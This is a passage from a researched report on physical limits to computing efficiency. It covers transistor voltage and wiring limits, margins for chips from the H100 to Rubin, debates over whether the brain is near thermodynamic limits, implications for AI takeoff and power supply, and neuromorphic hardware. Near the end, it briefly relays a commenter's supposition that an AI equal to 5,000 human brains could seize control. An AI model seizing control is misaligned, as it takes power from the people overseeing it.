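The number of switches adds the most uncertainty, because it has the widest range and multiplies both energies. It depends on design more than on physics, since a chip specialised for one kind of arithmetic needs fewer control circuits but can do fewer other tasks. Among the physical parameters, voltage matters most because the formula squares it. According to *Energy Efficiency in the AI Computing Era* (Carobolante, 2024), a talk by an Intel engineer, changing an ordinary supply voltage by 10 millivolts (mV) alters a processor's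 power by 3 per cent.

### What stops the voltage falling

A transistor's gate controls the current by raising or lowering a barrier that electrons must cross. At room temperature, every 60 mV added to the barrier reduces the number of electrons with enough thermal energy to cross it by a factor of ten. The change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold, called the subthreshold swing, is therefore at least 60 mV. This minimum depends only on temperature, so making an ordinary transistor smaller or from a different material can't lower it.

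The subthreshold swing matters because a logic circuit has to distinguish on from off. In theory a transistor circuit can work at 36 mV, but its on current would be only four times its off current. Ho and colleagues think the error correction needed at that voltage would cancel the energy savings, and set their lower bound at 0.1 V.

The table shows the effect of lower voltages in their model, with every other parameter set to the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. Energies are in attojoules (1 aJ = 10^-18 J), and the transistors' own switching adds 52 aJ in each row.

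| Supply voltage | Highest possible ratio of on to off current | Wire energy (aJ) | Total (aJ) | FP4 operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | 5 × 10^11 | 450 | 500 | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| 0.5 V | 2 × 10^8 | 230 | 280 | 3.5 × 10^15 |
| 0.2 V | 2,200 | 37 | 89 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 0.1 V | 46 | 9 | 61 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 V saves more than 80 per cent of the energy. Lowering it further to 0.1 V saves only about a third of the remainder, because the wires no longer account for most of the energy used.

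Even 0.2 V may be too low for a fast chip. If designers lower the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on, the current that charges the wires weakens. The circuit then slows down, and every transistor leaks for longer during each operation. Because of this leakage, the energy per operation of a 16-bit multiplier reaches its minimum at about 0.2 V and rises below that, according to studies cited by Ho and colleagues.

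Alternatively, designers can lower the threshold voltage as well, which preserves speed but increases leakage tenfold for every 60 mV. Lowering it by 0.2 V would multiply leakage by about 2,000. The 0.01 W calculated above would become more than 20 W, a hundred times what the chip would use for everything else at the estimated limit. Another cited paper concludes that a practical chip needs at least 0.5 V: 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 V to provide enough current.

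Running chips more slowly to save energy is uneconomical because an operator needs more of them to do the same work. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Halving its speed would double the hardware cost per operation.

The newest transistors are already near the top of the model's range. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that those in the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, perform especially well below 0.6 V. The 2022 IRDS also projects 0.6 V. Engineers have passed supposed voltage limits before, as an Intel speaker pointed out in a talk reported by SemiWiki, but those limits came from manufacturing and design. The 60 mV rule instead follows from how heat spreads the energies of electrons.

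### How much room is left

To compare their limit with the H100, which has no FP4 mode, Ho and colleagues had to convert it to FP16. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. Sixteen bits then take (16/4)² = 16 times as much energy as four:

4.7 × 10^15 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule

2.9 × 10^14 ÷ 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 207

On this estimate, conventional chips have an even chance of becoming 207 times as efficient as the H100 before progress ends. Allowing for the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues expect a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement.

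Chips released since then allow a test of the conversion. At the same rated power, Blackwell does 4 times as many operations in FP4 as in FP16, Blackwell Ultra 6 times and Rubin 8.75 times. None of these ratios is close to the conversion's 16, and the two higher ones partly reflect NVIDIA's decision to favour FP4 over other formats. Much of a real chip's energy is used to move numbers, which takes energy in proportion to their length, and to run control circuits, whose energy use hardly depends on length. If the ratio at the limit were 4 instead of 16, the FP16 limit would be 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J and the H100's margin about 830.

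A chip near the limit would have eliminated most of its overhead, so its ratio should be closer to 16 than the ratios of today's chips are. Comparing FP4 with FP4 avoids the need to estimate this ratio.

| Chip | FP4 operations per joule | Margin below 4.7 × 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (2024) | 8.3 × 10^12 | 560 times |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 10.7 × 10^12 | 440 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 15.2 × 10^12 | 310 times |

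Rubin has more room left for improvement by this measure than the H100 had by the published measure, even though Rubin is four years newer. The published margin of 207 therefore looks too low for chips that work in FP4.

The model can also be checked against Rubin, which has about 330 billion transistors, or some 23,000 for each FP4 operation it does per cycle. If a tenth of them switch, that is 2,300 switches per operation. With present-day wires (240 nm per switch, 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre) and 0.7 V, the wire formula gives 0.054 pJ per operation, close to the 0.066 pJ implied by Rubin's ratings. Some agreement is inevitable because the wire length was fitted to the H100's power, but the formula still gives roughly the right energy for a different chip and number format.

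The same formula gives a smaller margin under less optimistic assumptions about wires and voltage. If chipmakers achieve only what the 2022 IRDS forecasts (a 38 nm gate pitch, 0.6 V and no reduction in capacitance), and each operation takes 300 switches, the middle of the range, the limit is about 2.4 × 10^14 FP4 operations per joule, or 16 times Rubin's rating. Shorter wires and lower voltage contribute less than a factor of two. Chip designers would have to achieve most of the rest by cutting the number of switches per operation from 2,300 to 300.

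### When progress could end

At Epoch AI's faster rate of improvement, 40 per cent a year, a 207-fold gain takes

ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years

which from the H100's launch in 2022 leads to 2038. With a doubling every three years, Epoch AI's slower rate, it takes 23 years. The table repeats the calculation for Rubin, starting from 2026.

| Starting point and limit | Margin | Reached at 40% a year | Reached with a three-year doubling |
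|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in FP16, published limit | 207 times | 2038 | 2045 |
| Rubin in FP4, central limit | 310 times | 2043 | 2051 |
| Rubin, limit one standard deviation lower | 62 times | 2038 | 2044 |
| Rubin, limit one standard deviation higher | 1,550 times | 2048 | 2058 |
| Rubin, IRDS forecasts for wires and voltage | 16 times | 2034 | 2038 |

Because growth is exponential, a 25-fold uncertainty about the limit moves the date by only ten years at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. The pace of progress matters about as much. The slower rate is probably the better guide because it leaves out gains from adding matrix units, which chips already have, and from switching to shorter numbers, which can't shrink a margin measured in FP4. Each remaining improvement will probably be harder than the one before, so progress should slow well before these dates.

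Older forecasts focused on the Landauer limit itself. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that the historical trend would reach it within 15 to 60 years. To get there, conventional chips would first have to overcome the limits on reliability, wires and voltage. Even the central CMOS limit, for 4-bit numbers, is more than 6,000 times lower than Forethought's Landauer figure for 8-bit numbers. More recent work has tended to treat the Landauer limit as a theoretical reference point. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on that scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". For conventional chips, Forethought adopts the 200-fold margin that Ho and colleagues calculated.

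### What the industry expects

The IRDS forecasts progress in transistors, not whole chips, and it is pessimistic about energy. Its chapter on conventional scaling, *More Moore* (2020), sets a target of at least 30 per cent less energy per switch with each new manufacturing generation. It forecasts an average reduction of only 11 per cent over the six generations from 2020 to 2034, because capacitance and voltage are falling so slowly. Five steps of 11 per cent add up to

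1 ÷ 0.89^5 ≈ 1.8 times

in 14 years. Improvement of 40 per cent a year over the same period would come to 111 times, so about 60-fold would have to come from elsewhere, such as shorter numbers, leaner designs and better packaging.

IRDS also expects transistors to stop shrinking sideways after 2031, since each needs about 14 nm for its electrical contact. Stacking them fits more on a chip but makes heat harder to remove. IRDS forecasts that keeping power density constant would require the average clock speed to fall to 0.8 GHz by 2034, although the circuits could run at 2.9 GHz. The only solution it identifies for reducing power further is transistors with a subthreshold swing below 60 mV, and most candidates so far are too slow to replace CMOS at normal voltages.

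A newer edition of the roadmap does not seem to have changed the picture. *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* (Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, 2025) plots 45 years of conference results followed by the roadmap's 2024 forecasts. The nominal size of each generation keeps shrinking almost exponentially, while improvements in speed and energy have slowed.

In 2022 the US Department of Energy launched a much more ambitious programme, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2). It aims to double efficiency every two years for 20 years, which would multiply it by 1,024, a figure the programme rounds to 1,000. Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report that 65 organisations had pledged to cooperate by April 2024. SLAC (2026), the national laboratory that helps run the programme, scheduled a meeting for September 2026 on how to reach the 1,000-fold gain.

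Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in a draft of the first version of *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, say that they intend the programme's goal neither as a forecast nor as a way to pick winning technologies. They review 55 technologies and expect none to reach the goal alone. In the near term they look to simpler instructions, and after that to devices that switch at lower voltages, such as the tunnel transistor. Electrons in a tunnel transistor pass through the barrier instead of over it, so the 60 mV rule does not apply. Gains of 100 to 1,000 times would depend on quantum and nature-inspired computing, and on designing software and hardware together.

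A 1,000-fold gain is about five times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how much conventional chips can improve on the H100. If their results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that conventional chips can improve that much. EES2 can still meet its goal if they can't, because it also counts savings from software, power supplies and devices outside conventional CMOS, which their model leaves out.

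## Is the brain near the physical limits, and what follows for AI progress

Conventional chips can probably become a few hundred times as efficient as they are now. Published estimates of how far the brain is from its physical limits range from a factor of 1.26 to 100 million. Some forecasters use such estimates to predict how quickly AI could surpass people after matching them.

### The brain's erasure budget

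Landauer's limit is slightly higher in the brain than in a chip at room temperature, because the brain is at about 310 kelvin:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10^-21 J

20 W ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Cold weather doesn't change this. The physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the brain has to shed its heat through the blood and skull, so their temperature is the relevant one.

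By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second, so 20 W provides enough energy for 10^7 to 10^8 erasures per synaptic event. The marginal energy of one event is much smaller, 11 femtojoules (fJ) by Lennie's figures, but is still enough for 3.7 million erasures. That is a very large number if the event only applies a weight of about five bits and adds the result to a total.

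In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith used the erasure budget to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. The bound depends on how many bits one FLOP erases. An 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, and current designs for an 8-bit digital multiplier erase about 512.

| Assumption | Most FLOP/s on 20 W |
|---|---|
| One erasure per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erasures per FLOP | 9 × 10^20 |
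| One ATP molecule per FLOP | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules per FLOP | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erasures per FLOP | about 10^19 |

The row for ten ATP molecules reflects Christiano's view. He was very confident that the brain needs at least that many to do the equivalent of one FLOP.

None of these ceilings is strict, because a hard computation need not lose any information. Splitting a number into its two prime factors can take many FLOP, but it loses no information because multiplying the factors gives the number back. A brain that worked this way could do the equivalent of many FLOP per erasure. Carlsmith thinks this is very unlikely, since it would require components that waste almost no energy, and the brain's components are large, warm and noisy. He acknowledges that this argument is about the brain's parts and hardly relies on Landauer's principle.

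The physicists he consulted mostly expected the brain to fall far short of the limit. Riedel accepted the budget as a maximum, but pointed out that much of the brain's activity, such as maintaining cells, releases heat without computing anything. The nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the few bits in the message require. Jared Kaplan, in notes published by Open Philanthropy, called the calculation a very reasonable loose upper bound. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute cited the spike, which takes 10^10 to 10^11 kT to transmit one bit. Lennie's 190 picojoules per human spike, about 4 × 10^10 kT, falls within that range.

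Measurements on blowflies also put the energy used per bit far above Landauer's limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work by Laughlin and colleagues in which one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10^-14 J, some 17 million times the limit. The same passage equates this with 10,000 ATP molecules, but at 8 × 10^-20 J each, those would supply only 8 × 10^-16 J, which is still about 280,000 times the limit.

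Levy and Calvert's factor of 10^8 compares the energy a neuron uses for computation with the best possible number of bits per joule. Other figures in their 2020 paper give a similar result. They put a neuron's information rate at a little over 7 bits a second, or 1.3 × 10^11 bits a second for the cortex's 19 billion neurons. At 0.2 W, each bit takes 1.5 × 10^-12 J, which is 5 × 10^8 times the limit.

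This method counts only the neuron's output as necessary work. In the same analysis, a neuron combines 2,000 or more inputs before it fires, so the factor would be thousands of times smaller if handling each input also counted. Much of the dispute about the brain's efficiency is about how much necessary work to attribute to a synapse.

### Cannell's case

In his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell concludes that the brain uses at most about ten times as much energy as a machine of the same size that does the same work with the smallest possible parts. He credits synapses with a great deal of computation. He also assumes that the machine, like a chip or a brain, is irreversible, meaning that it turns the energy of its signals into heat at every step.

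Cannell works in electronvolts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, 1.6 × 10^-19 J, or about 54 times Landauer's limit at body temperature. The error formula in the previous section implies that a bit held by a barrier of 0.1 eV fails about once in 50 tries, and one held by 1 eV about once in 6 × 10^16. Cannell takes 0.1 eV as the energy needed for an unreliable bit and 1 eV as the energy needed for a reliable one.

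He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses up one unit of bit energy. That comes to about 10^-19 J per nanometre, or 100 fJ per millimetre, and perhaps 10 fJ with weak signals and elaborate error correction. He assumes that the brain's axons and dendrites carry 10 bits a second on average. His result implies a total length of about 10^18 nanometres, or a million kilometres:

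10 bits/s × 10^-19 J/nm × 10^18 nm = 1 W

Levy and Calvert estimate that communication in the cortex uses 3.5 W, which by this calculation is only a few times the minimum.

For synapses, Cannell's argument rests on noise. A synapse passes on its signal as a crowd of ions, and each ion has some chance of failing to do its part. With N ions, the random variation in the total grows as √N, so the synapse can signal only about √N distinct levels. Eight bits means 256 levels:

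N = 256² ≈ 65,000

Cannell rounds this to 10^5. At 0.1 eV per ion, one 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,600 eV, or 1 fJ, so the 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second he attributes to the brain take 0.1 to 1 W. Real synapses are fairly close to Cannell's minimum. Lennie's figures imply about 420,000 sodium ions per successful transmission, and his 11 fJ for the whole event is about ten times the minimum energy.

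The same reasoning explains why the brain is so slow. Its voltages would allow switching at millions of cycles a second, but energy use rises in proportion to speed. Cannell estimates that a brain would draw around 10 kW at a megahertz and 10 MW at a gigahertz.

As a cross-check, he notes that a 2021 graphics processor used ten to a hundred times the energy of an equivalent minimal machine, while the brain achieves similar throughput on a thirtieth of the processor's power. Ho and colleagues' later estimate of the limits for conventional chips only partly supports this. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, which is about 6 times below their limit for FP16 and 94 times below their limit for FP4.

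### Which parts of the argument survive

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post written in reply to Cannell, rejects each of these steps as a claim about thermodynamics. However reliable a bit is, only kT ln 2 has to become heat when a circuit erases it, because the circuit can in principle recover the rest of the energy that held the bit in place. Moving a bit has no minimum cost either. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing, and whoever stops it can get back the energy that set it moving. Nor does anything oblige a machine to multiply with analogue signals. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and discards them erases at most 16 bits, which takes less than

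16 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV

Cannell replied that his claim was about conventional irreversible computers, which include the brain and are the only kind people know how to build at scale. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. The next section covers reversible hardware, which could avoid some of these energy losses.

The concession matters because the answer depends so much on the choice of machine. In the table, a synaptic event uses 11 fJ, or about 69,000 eV. The 3,000 transistors are Sarpeshkar's figure for an 8-bit digital multiplier, with each assumed to switch once.

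| Way of multiplying two 8-bit numbers | Minimum energy (eV) | Energy of a synaptic event compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, erasing only the inputs, at kT ln 2 per bit | 0.32 | 210,000 times |
| Digital, erasing 512 bits, at kT ln 2 per bit | 10 | 7,000 times |
| Digital, switching 3,000 transistors at 1 eV each, wires excluded | 3,000 | 23 times |
| Analogue, with 65,000 ions at 0.1 eV each | 6,600 | 10 times |

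The top row is the physical limit, and the bottom two rows describe hardware somebody might build. Cannell's point about reliability is right for such hardware. An ordinary switch needs a barrier of 40 to 70 kT (1.0 to 1.8 eV) for a large chip to run without constant errors, so his 1 eV is if anything a little low.

Cannell's wire model is weaker. The standard formula, capacitance times voltage squared, gives 98 fJ per millimetre for a chip's wire at 0.7 V, almost exactly his figure. But in that formula the energy depends on the shape of the wire and its insulation, not on nanometre tiles, and at 0.1 V it gives 2 fJ per millimetre, a fifth of the minimum in his model at that voltage. Long cables also use less energy than his main figure implies. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link can run over 100 metres of copper, which would take 100 W at 10^-19 J per nanometre. Real links need a few watts at each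 end, because the signal travels as a wave that loses only a small part of its energy in each metre. Cannell has replied that cables fall within the range of his model, which is roughly true of his lower figure. Still, a thicker cable loses less, so no fixed energy per nanometre can be a law of physics. A fixed value is a fair rule of thumb for thin wires on a chip, and perhaps for axons, which have to recharge their membrane along their whole length.

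The minimum energy depends most on the assumption of eight bits, which is also the assumption with the least support. The number of ions needed grows with the square of the number of levels. At 4.7 bits, the estimate of synaptic precision that Olin-Ammentorp uses, a synapse needs about 700 ions instead of 65,000, and the minimum falls from 1 fJ to about 0.01 fJ. A real synaptic event then uses a thousand times the minimum.

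Cannell defends the higher precision by arguing that artificial networks need about eight bits per weight to learn well, and that a minority of very precise synapses would account for most of the energy use. But he accepts that about four bits can be enough when a network is only passing signals forward. A synapse could store its strength precisely without transmitting it precisely. Lennie assumes that half of all spikes arriving at a synapse release no neurotransmitter. If so, the synapse can't deliver an accurate 8-bit product every time.

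Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its development stops, raised a related objection in a comment on the post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. One spike at one synapse involves some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, and the cell has to pump them all back. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such a redundant process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and updates its weight, which takes more work than a simple switch. That is true, but it explains the number of ions only if the extra ions provide precision that the brain uses.

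If synapses work at about five bits, their minimum energy is negligible and the wiring determines the total minimum. Cannell's range for the wiring is 0.1 to 1 W, so the brain's 20 W would be 20 to 200 times what a conventional machine of the same size and layout would need. That seems a better estimate than a factor of ten, although the doubts about the wire model also apply to it.

### A claim of 1.26 times the limit

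Ma and Guo, two engineers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, make a much stronger claim. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), they calculated that the brain runs at 1.26 times Landauer's limit itself, with no allowance for reliability or wires. They repeated the figure in a journal article, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026).

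They model the brain as clusters of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes, and estimate that it performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They assume that each operation erases two 64-bit numbers:

6.24 × 10^18 × 128 bits × 2.97 × 10^-21 J ≈ 2.37 W

The calculation uses 3 W, a figure attributed to Lennie, for the brain's actual power consumption on computing and communication. Dividing 3 by 2.37 gives about 1.26.

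The 128 bits are hard to justify. An operation that turns two 64-bit numbers into one loses about 64 bits, which doubles the ratio. There is also no sign that neurons work at 64-bit precision, a standard that engineers chose for scientific computing. An operation on two 4.7-bit inputs would lose at most 9.4 bits.

The operation rate is a bigger problem. Ma and Guo derive it from an estimate that the brain stores 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, thousands of times the previous maximum they cite. Spread over 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, this is about 140,000 bits per synapse. Their formula yields the published rate only if the brain works through its whole memory about 20 times a second. As a check, they count each spike as roughly one FLOP for every synapse on the neuron, and get at most 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. To reach that rate, neurons would have to average 200 spikes a second, even with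 100,000 synapses each. Lennie, whose 3 W figure they use, had already ruled out an average as high as 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex.

| Operations per second | Bits erased by each | Landauer minimum | 3 W compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.37 W | 1.26 times |
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 64 | 1.19 W | 2.5 times |
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 9.4 | 0.17 W | 17 times |
| 7 × 10^14 (synaptic events) | 9.4 | 0.00002 W | 150,000 times |

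Ma and Guo treat the closeness of 2.37 W to 3 W as support for their estimates of the brain's capacity. But Landauer's principle permits any rate below the limit, so a rate just under it doesn't confirm the estimates. The 2026 article does describe the limit as "merely a rough reference".

### From the brain's efficiency to the speed of AI progress

Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, according to Cannell, as quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. This is reasonable as a statement about fundamental physics. A synaptic event uses 3.7 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit, so if the event has to erase four bits, it uses about a million times the minimum energy.

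Cannell was concerned with what such a margin would imply for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If practical hardware could become a million times as efficient as the brain, AI that had just matched people would still have about two decades of ordinary hardware progress ahead of it, and might compress those decades into a short time by doing the research itself. If the brain is already near the practical limit, matching it would use up most of the possible gains, and takeoff would be slower. Cannell expected dramatic but mostly smooth change, leading to a technological singularity around 2048.

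The efficiency limit for conventional chips is much less than a million times the brain's efficiency, unless the brain does very little computing. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of that limit, 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, is 94 times the brain's efficiency if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and 9,400 times if it performs 10^13 FLOP/s. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the limit is slightly below the brain's efficiency.

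Cannell also predicts that AI of human ability will become feasible only near the end of hardware progress. This looks doubtful, because language models already hold conversations using less energy per word than a speaker's brain, by the count in an earlier section, on chips that could still become hundreds of times as efficient. The evidence isn't decisive, because a speaker's brain also does other things during a conversation.

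Critics in the discussions of Cannell's essay also argued that AI could improve enormously without better hardware efficiency. Better software is the most obvious route, since physical limits restrict the number of operations per joule, not how much a program achieves with each one. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head, which takes many spikes but corresponds to a single FLOP. If it takes a minute, the brain uses 1,200 J. An H100 running at its peak rate uses about 10^-11 J per 32-bit multiplication, some 10^14 times less, although its components are no closer to the physical limits than the brain's.

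Mental arithmetic is an extreme case, because evolution never shaped the brain for it. Cannell thinks evolution made the brain's learning methods reasonably efficient too, and points out that he predicted the success of scaling up brain-like networks. He concedes that this argument is weaker and less quantitative than the one about energy. Possible software gains therefore remain the largest gap in the argument that an efficient brain implies a slow takeoff.

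Another route is to make more chips. In 2023 Cannell objected that NVIDIA made only a few hundred thousand high-end processors a year and couldn't quickly increase output by orders of magnitude. Supply has grown faster than this suggested. By March 2025 a single machine, xAI's Colossus, contained 200,000 high-end processors.

### Electricity, wages and the supply of power

One commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* thought the whole question of energy efficiency beside the point. A server that did a person's work on 1,000 times the power of a brain would still use less than the local minimum wage in electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the price implied by the H100's running costs in the previous section, the sum is

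20 kW × $0.10 per kWh = $2 an hour

This is well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, but the chips cost far more than the electricity. Twenty kilowatts is the rated power of about 29 H100s. At the 2023 price of $30,000 each, they would cost about $860,000, or nearly $20 an hour over a five-year life. A machine that inefficient would be too expensive for minimum-wage work but still much cheaper than a lawyer or an engineer. If a single H100 could do the job, the chip and electricity together would cost about 75 cents an hour.

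The cost per hour also does not account for how much electricity is available. Cannell replied that the world generates less than 5 × 10^12 W, enough for 250 million machines of 20 kW even if nothing else used any. Data centres use a small fraction of that, about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or an average of 47 × 10^9 W. The IEA projection that Sharma cites is about 945 TWh in 2030. The table shows how many human-equivalent machines each supply could run if it powered nothing else.

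| Supply | At 20 W each | At 1 kW each | At 20 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2024 | 2.4 billion | 47 million | 2.4 million |
| Data centres in 2030, projected | 5.4 billion | 108 million | 5.4 million |
| All electricity, by Cannell's figure | 250 billion | 5 billion | 250 million |

An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and power conversion. If replacing one worker took a machine drawing 20 kW, all the data centres expected in 2030 could replace only a few million workers, however cheap each machine was to run, whereas at the brain's 20 W they could replace more than half of humanity. Efficiency therefore strongly affects how many machines can run at once but has little effect on whether any one of them is worth running.

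Sharma is less worried about supply. Data centres use only about 0.24 per cent of the world's primary energy, and he argues that the energy available today could support far more machine cognition than people use. That is true of total energy, but primary energy includes fuel for cars and furnaces, and turning it into electricity for chips takes power stations, grid connections and years of construction.

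The power needed by the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year, while the electricity supply for all data centres is projected to grow by about 15 per cent a year. If that power doubled five more times from Colossus's 300 million watts in early 2025, the leading machine of 2030 would need nearly a tenth of the supply projected for all the world's data centres. Sharma estimates that AI accounted for between 5 and 30 per cent of data-centre computing in 2024, so AI can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. After that, with electricity growing at 15 per cent a year and chip efficiency at 40 per cent, computing could grow by about 61 per cent a year. If efficiency stopped improving, the rate would fall to 15 per cent. The limits on conventional chips would then slow AI much as Cannell argued, but through the supply of power instead of its price.

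Energy efficiency matters even more for robots, as Cannell pointed out, because they have to carry their own power. A 20 kW computer would drain a 1 kWh battery in three minutes.

A shortage of power is much less reassuring about the dangers that concern Yudkowsky, because they don't depend on AI replacing the world's workforce. The commenter who raised the point about wages thought an AI equivalent to 5,000 human brains could seize control. Even at 20 kW per brain, that AI would need 100 MW, the power of one large data centre.

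## Hardware built differently from conventional digital chips

A conventional chip uses most of its energy to move data, and it turns the energy of each signal's electric charge into heat. Engineers have built machines that avoid one or the other of these losses, and some report cutting energy use by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The savings depend heavily on the task and on the chip used for comparison.

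### Keeping every weight beside the arithmetic

IBM's NorthPole chip avoids fetching weights from external memory, which takes about 80 picojoules (pJ) per 16-bit weight on recent accelerators. Each of its 256 cores has arithmetic units and its own memory, and together the cores hold 192 megabytes. A model that doesn't fit on one chip is spread over many, with one or two cards for each layer. The weights stay in place, and only the small intermediate results for each token travel between cards.

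DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, give the best result for a model with 3 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each. One server with 16 cards generated 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users, and the cards drew 672 W:

672 W ÷ 28,356 tokens/s ≈ 0.024 J per token

The server itself draws 615 W when idle, so counting it nearly doubles the figure, to 0.045 J.

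This result is very good for speed but ordinary for energy. A B200 running the much larger Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 J per token in conversation, or 4.7 pJ per weight, compared with 7.9 pJ for NorthPole's cards. But the B200 reached that efficiency by sharing each fetch among 512 users. Even at 1,200 W, it would have given each user at most about 16 tokens a second, while NorthPole's users received about 1,000. NorthPole also uses a 12-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations older than the B200's.

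The design fits little memory on each chip, because this type of memory needs six transistors per bit and its cells have almost stopped shrinking. Large models therefore need a great many chips.

| Model | NorthPole cards | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 16 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 84 | 6 |
| 20 billion (GPT OSS) | 104 | 7 |
| 120 billion (GPT OSS) | 440 | 28 |

A single H100 can hold the model in the last row. Other chips of this type are also limited by their memory capacity. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs hundreds of these chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, but it holds only 44 gigabytes, about half the external memory of an H100.

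Memory makers have instead tried putting arithmetic units in the memory chips. In Samsung's version, these units can read data four times as fast as an outside processor could. But they take up space that would otherwise store data, and they are too weak for the more computationally demanding parts of a language model. Patel and Singh therefore expect such memory to work alongside GPUs, handling the steps that use each number only once or twice.

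### Computing only when a spike arrives

Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 avoid arithmetic on inputs that are zero. Each core stores the state of some neurons and the weights of their incoming synapses. When a neuron crosses its threshold, the chip sends a short message to every core that holds one of its targets. Those cores look up the weights and add them to the targets' totals. A neuron that stays below its threshold causes no messages, look-ups or additions.

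The savings can be very large on small tasks. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compared a simulation of a worm's nervous system on Loihi 2 with the same model run in NEURON, a standard simulation program, on a small NVIDIA Jetson computer. Loihi 2 used about 2,200 times less energy, mostly because it finished 1,211 times sooner. Its power was only about 1.8 times lower. NEURON is a general-purpose program, so software written for this one network might have narrowed the gap.

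Chips that compute so little can use most of their energy just staying switched on. In *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026), a 16-chip Loihi 2 board monitored the sound of machinery for faults. It used less energy per sample than a server processor and a V100-generation GPU, both several years old. The board drew 16 W when idle, although the network would probably fit on one chip. The projected total for a single chip is 1.93 W, of which 1.78 W, or 92 per cent, is static power.

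*SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models. Thirteen estimated energy by counting additions and multiplying by 0.9 pJ, the energy of one addition in an old 45 nm process, and none measured a neuromorphic chip. Counting additions leaves out the energy used to read the weights and send the spikes. It also leaves out static power, which makes up 58 to 88 per cent of the total in measured Loihi 2 workloads.

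Oh and Lee built a simulator that includes these costs. In simulation, three published spiking transformers running on Loihi 2 would use at least 10 to 26 times their reported energy, and 30 to 78 times with the most likely settings. However, after Oh and Lee calibrated the simulator on one Loihi 2 workload, its prediction for an audio task was 11 to 22 times too low.

With their settings, reading one weight takes about 26 times as much energy as the 45 nm addition, or 23 pJ. An H100 at its peak uses 1.4 pJ for an FP16 multiply-accumulate. Loihi 2 would therefore need to skip about 94 per cent of the operations to match the energy use of a fully busy H100, and if a spiking network runs for several time steps, the spikes in all of them count towards the total. The human cortex uses about 11 femtojoules per synaptic event, roughly 1/2,000 of this estimate for Loihi 2.

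SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. It simulates neurons in software on 152 small processors, each with a unit for matrix arithmetic. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, measured 2.77 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule on ordinary neural-network layers with all weights on the chip. They list 2.68 × 10^12 for a Jetson, so the two are nearly equally efficient. Fully connected layers, which make up much of a language model, used only 16 to 19 per cent of SpiNNaker2's multipliers.

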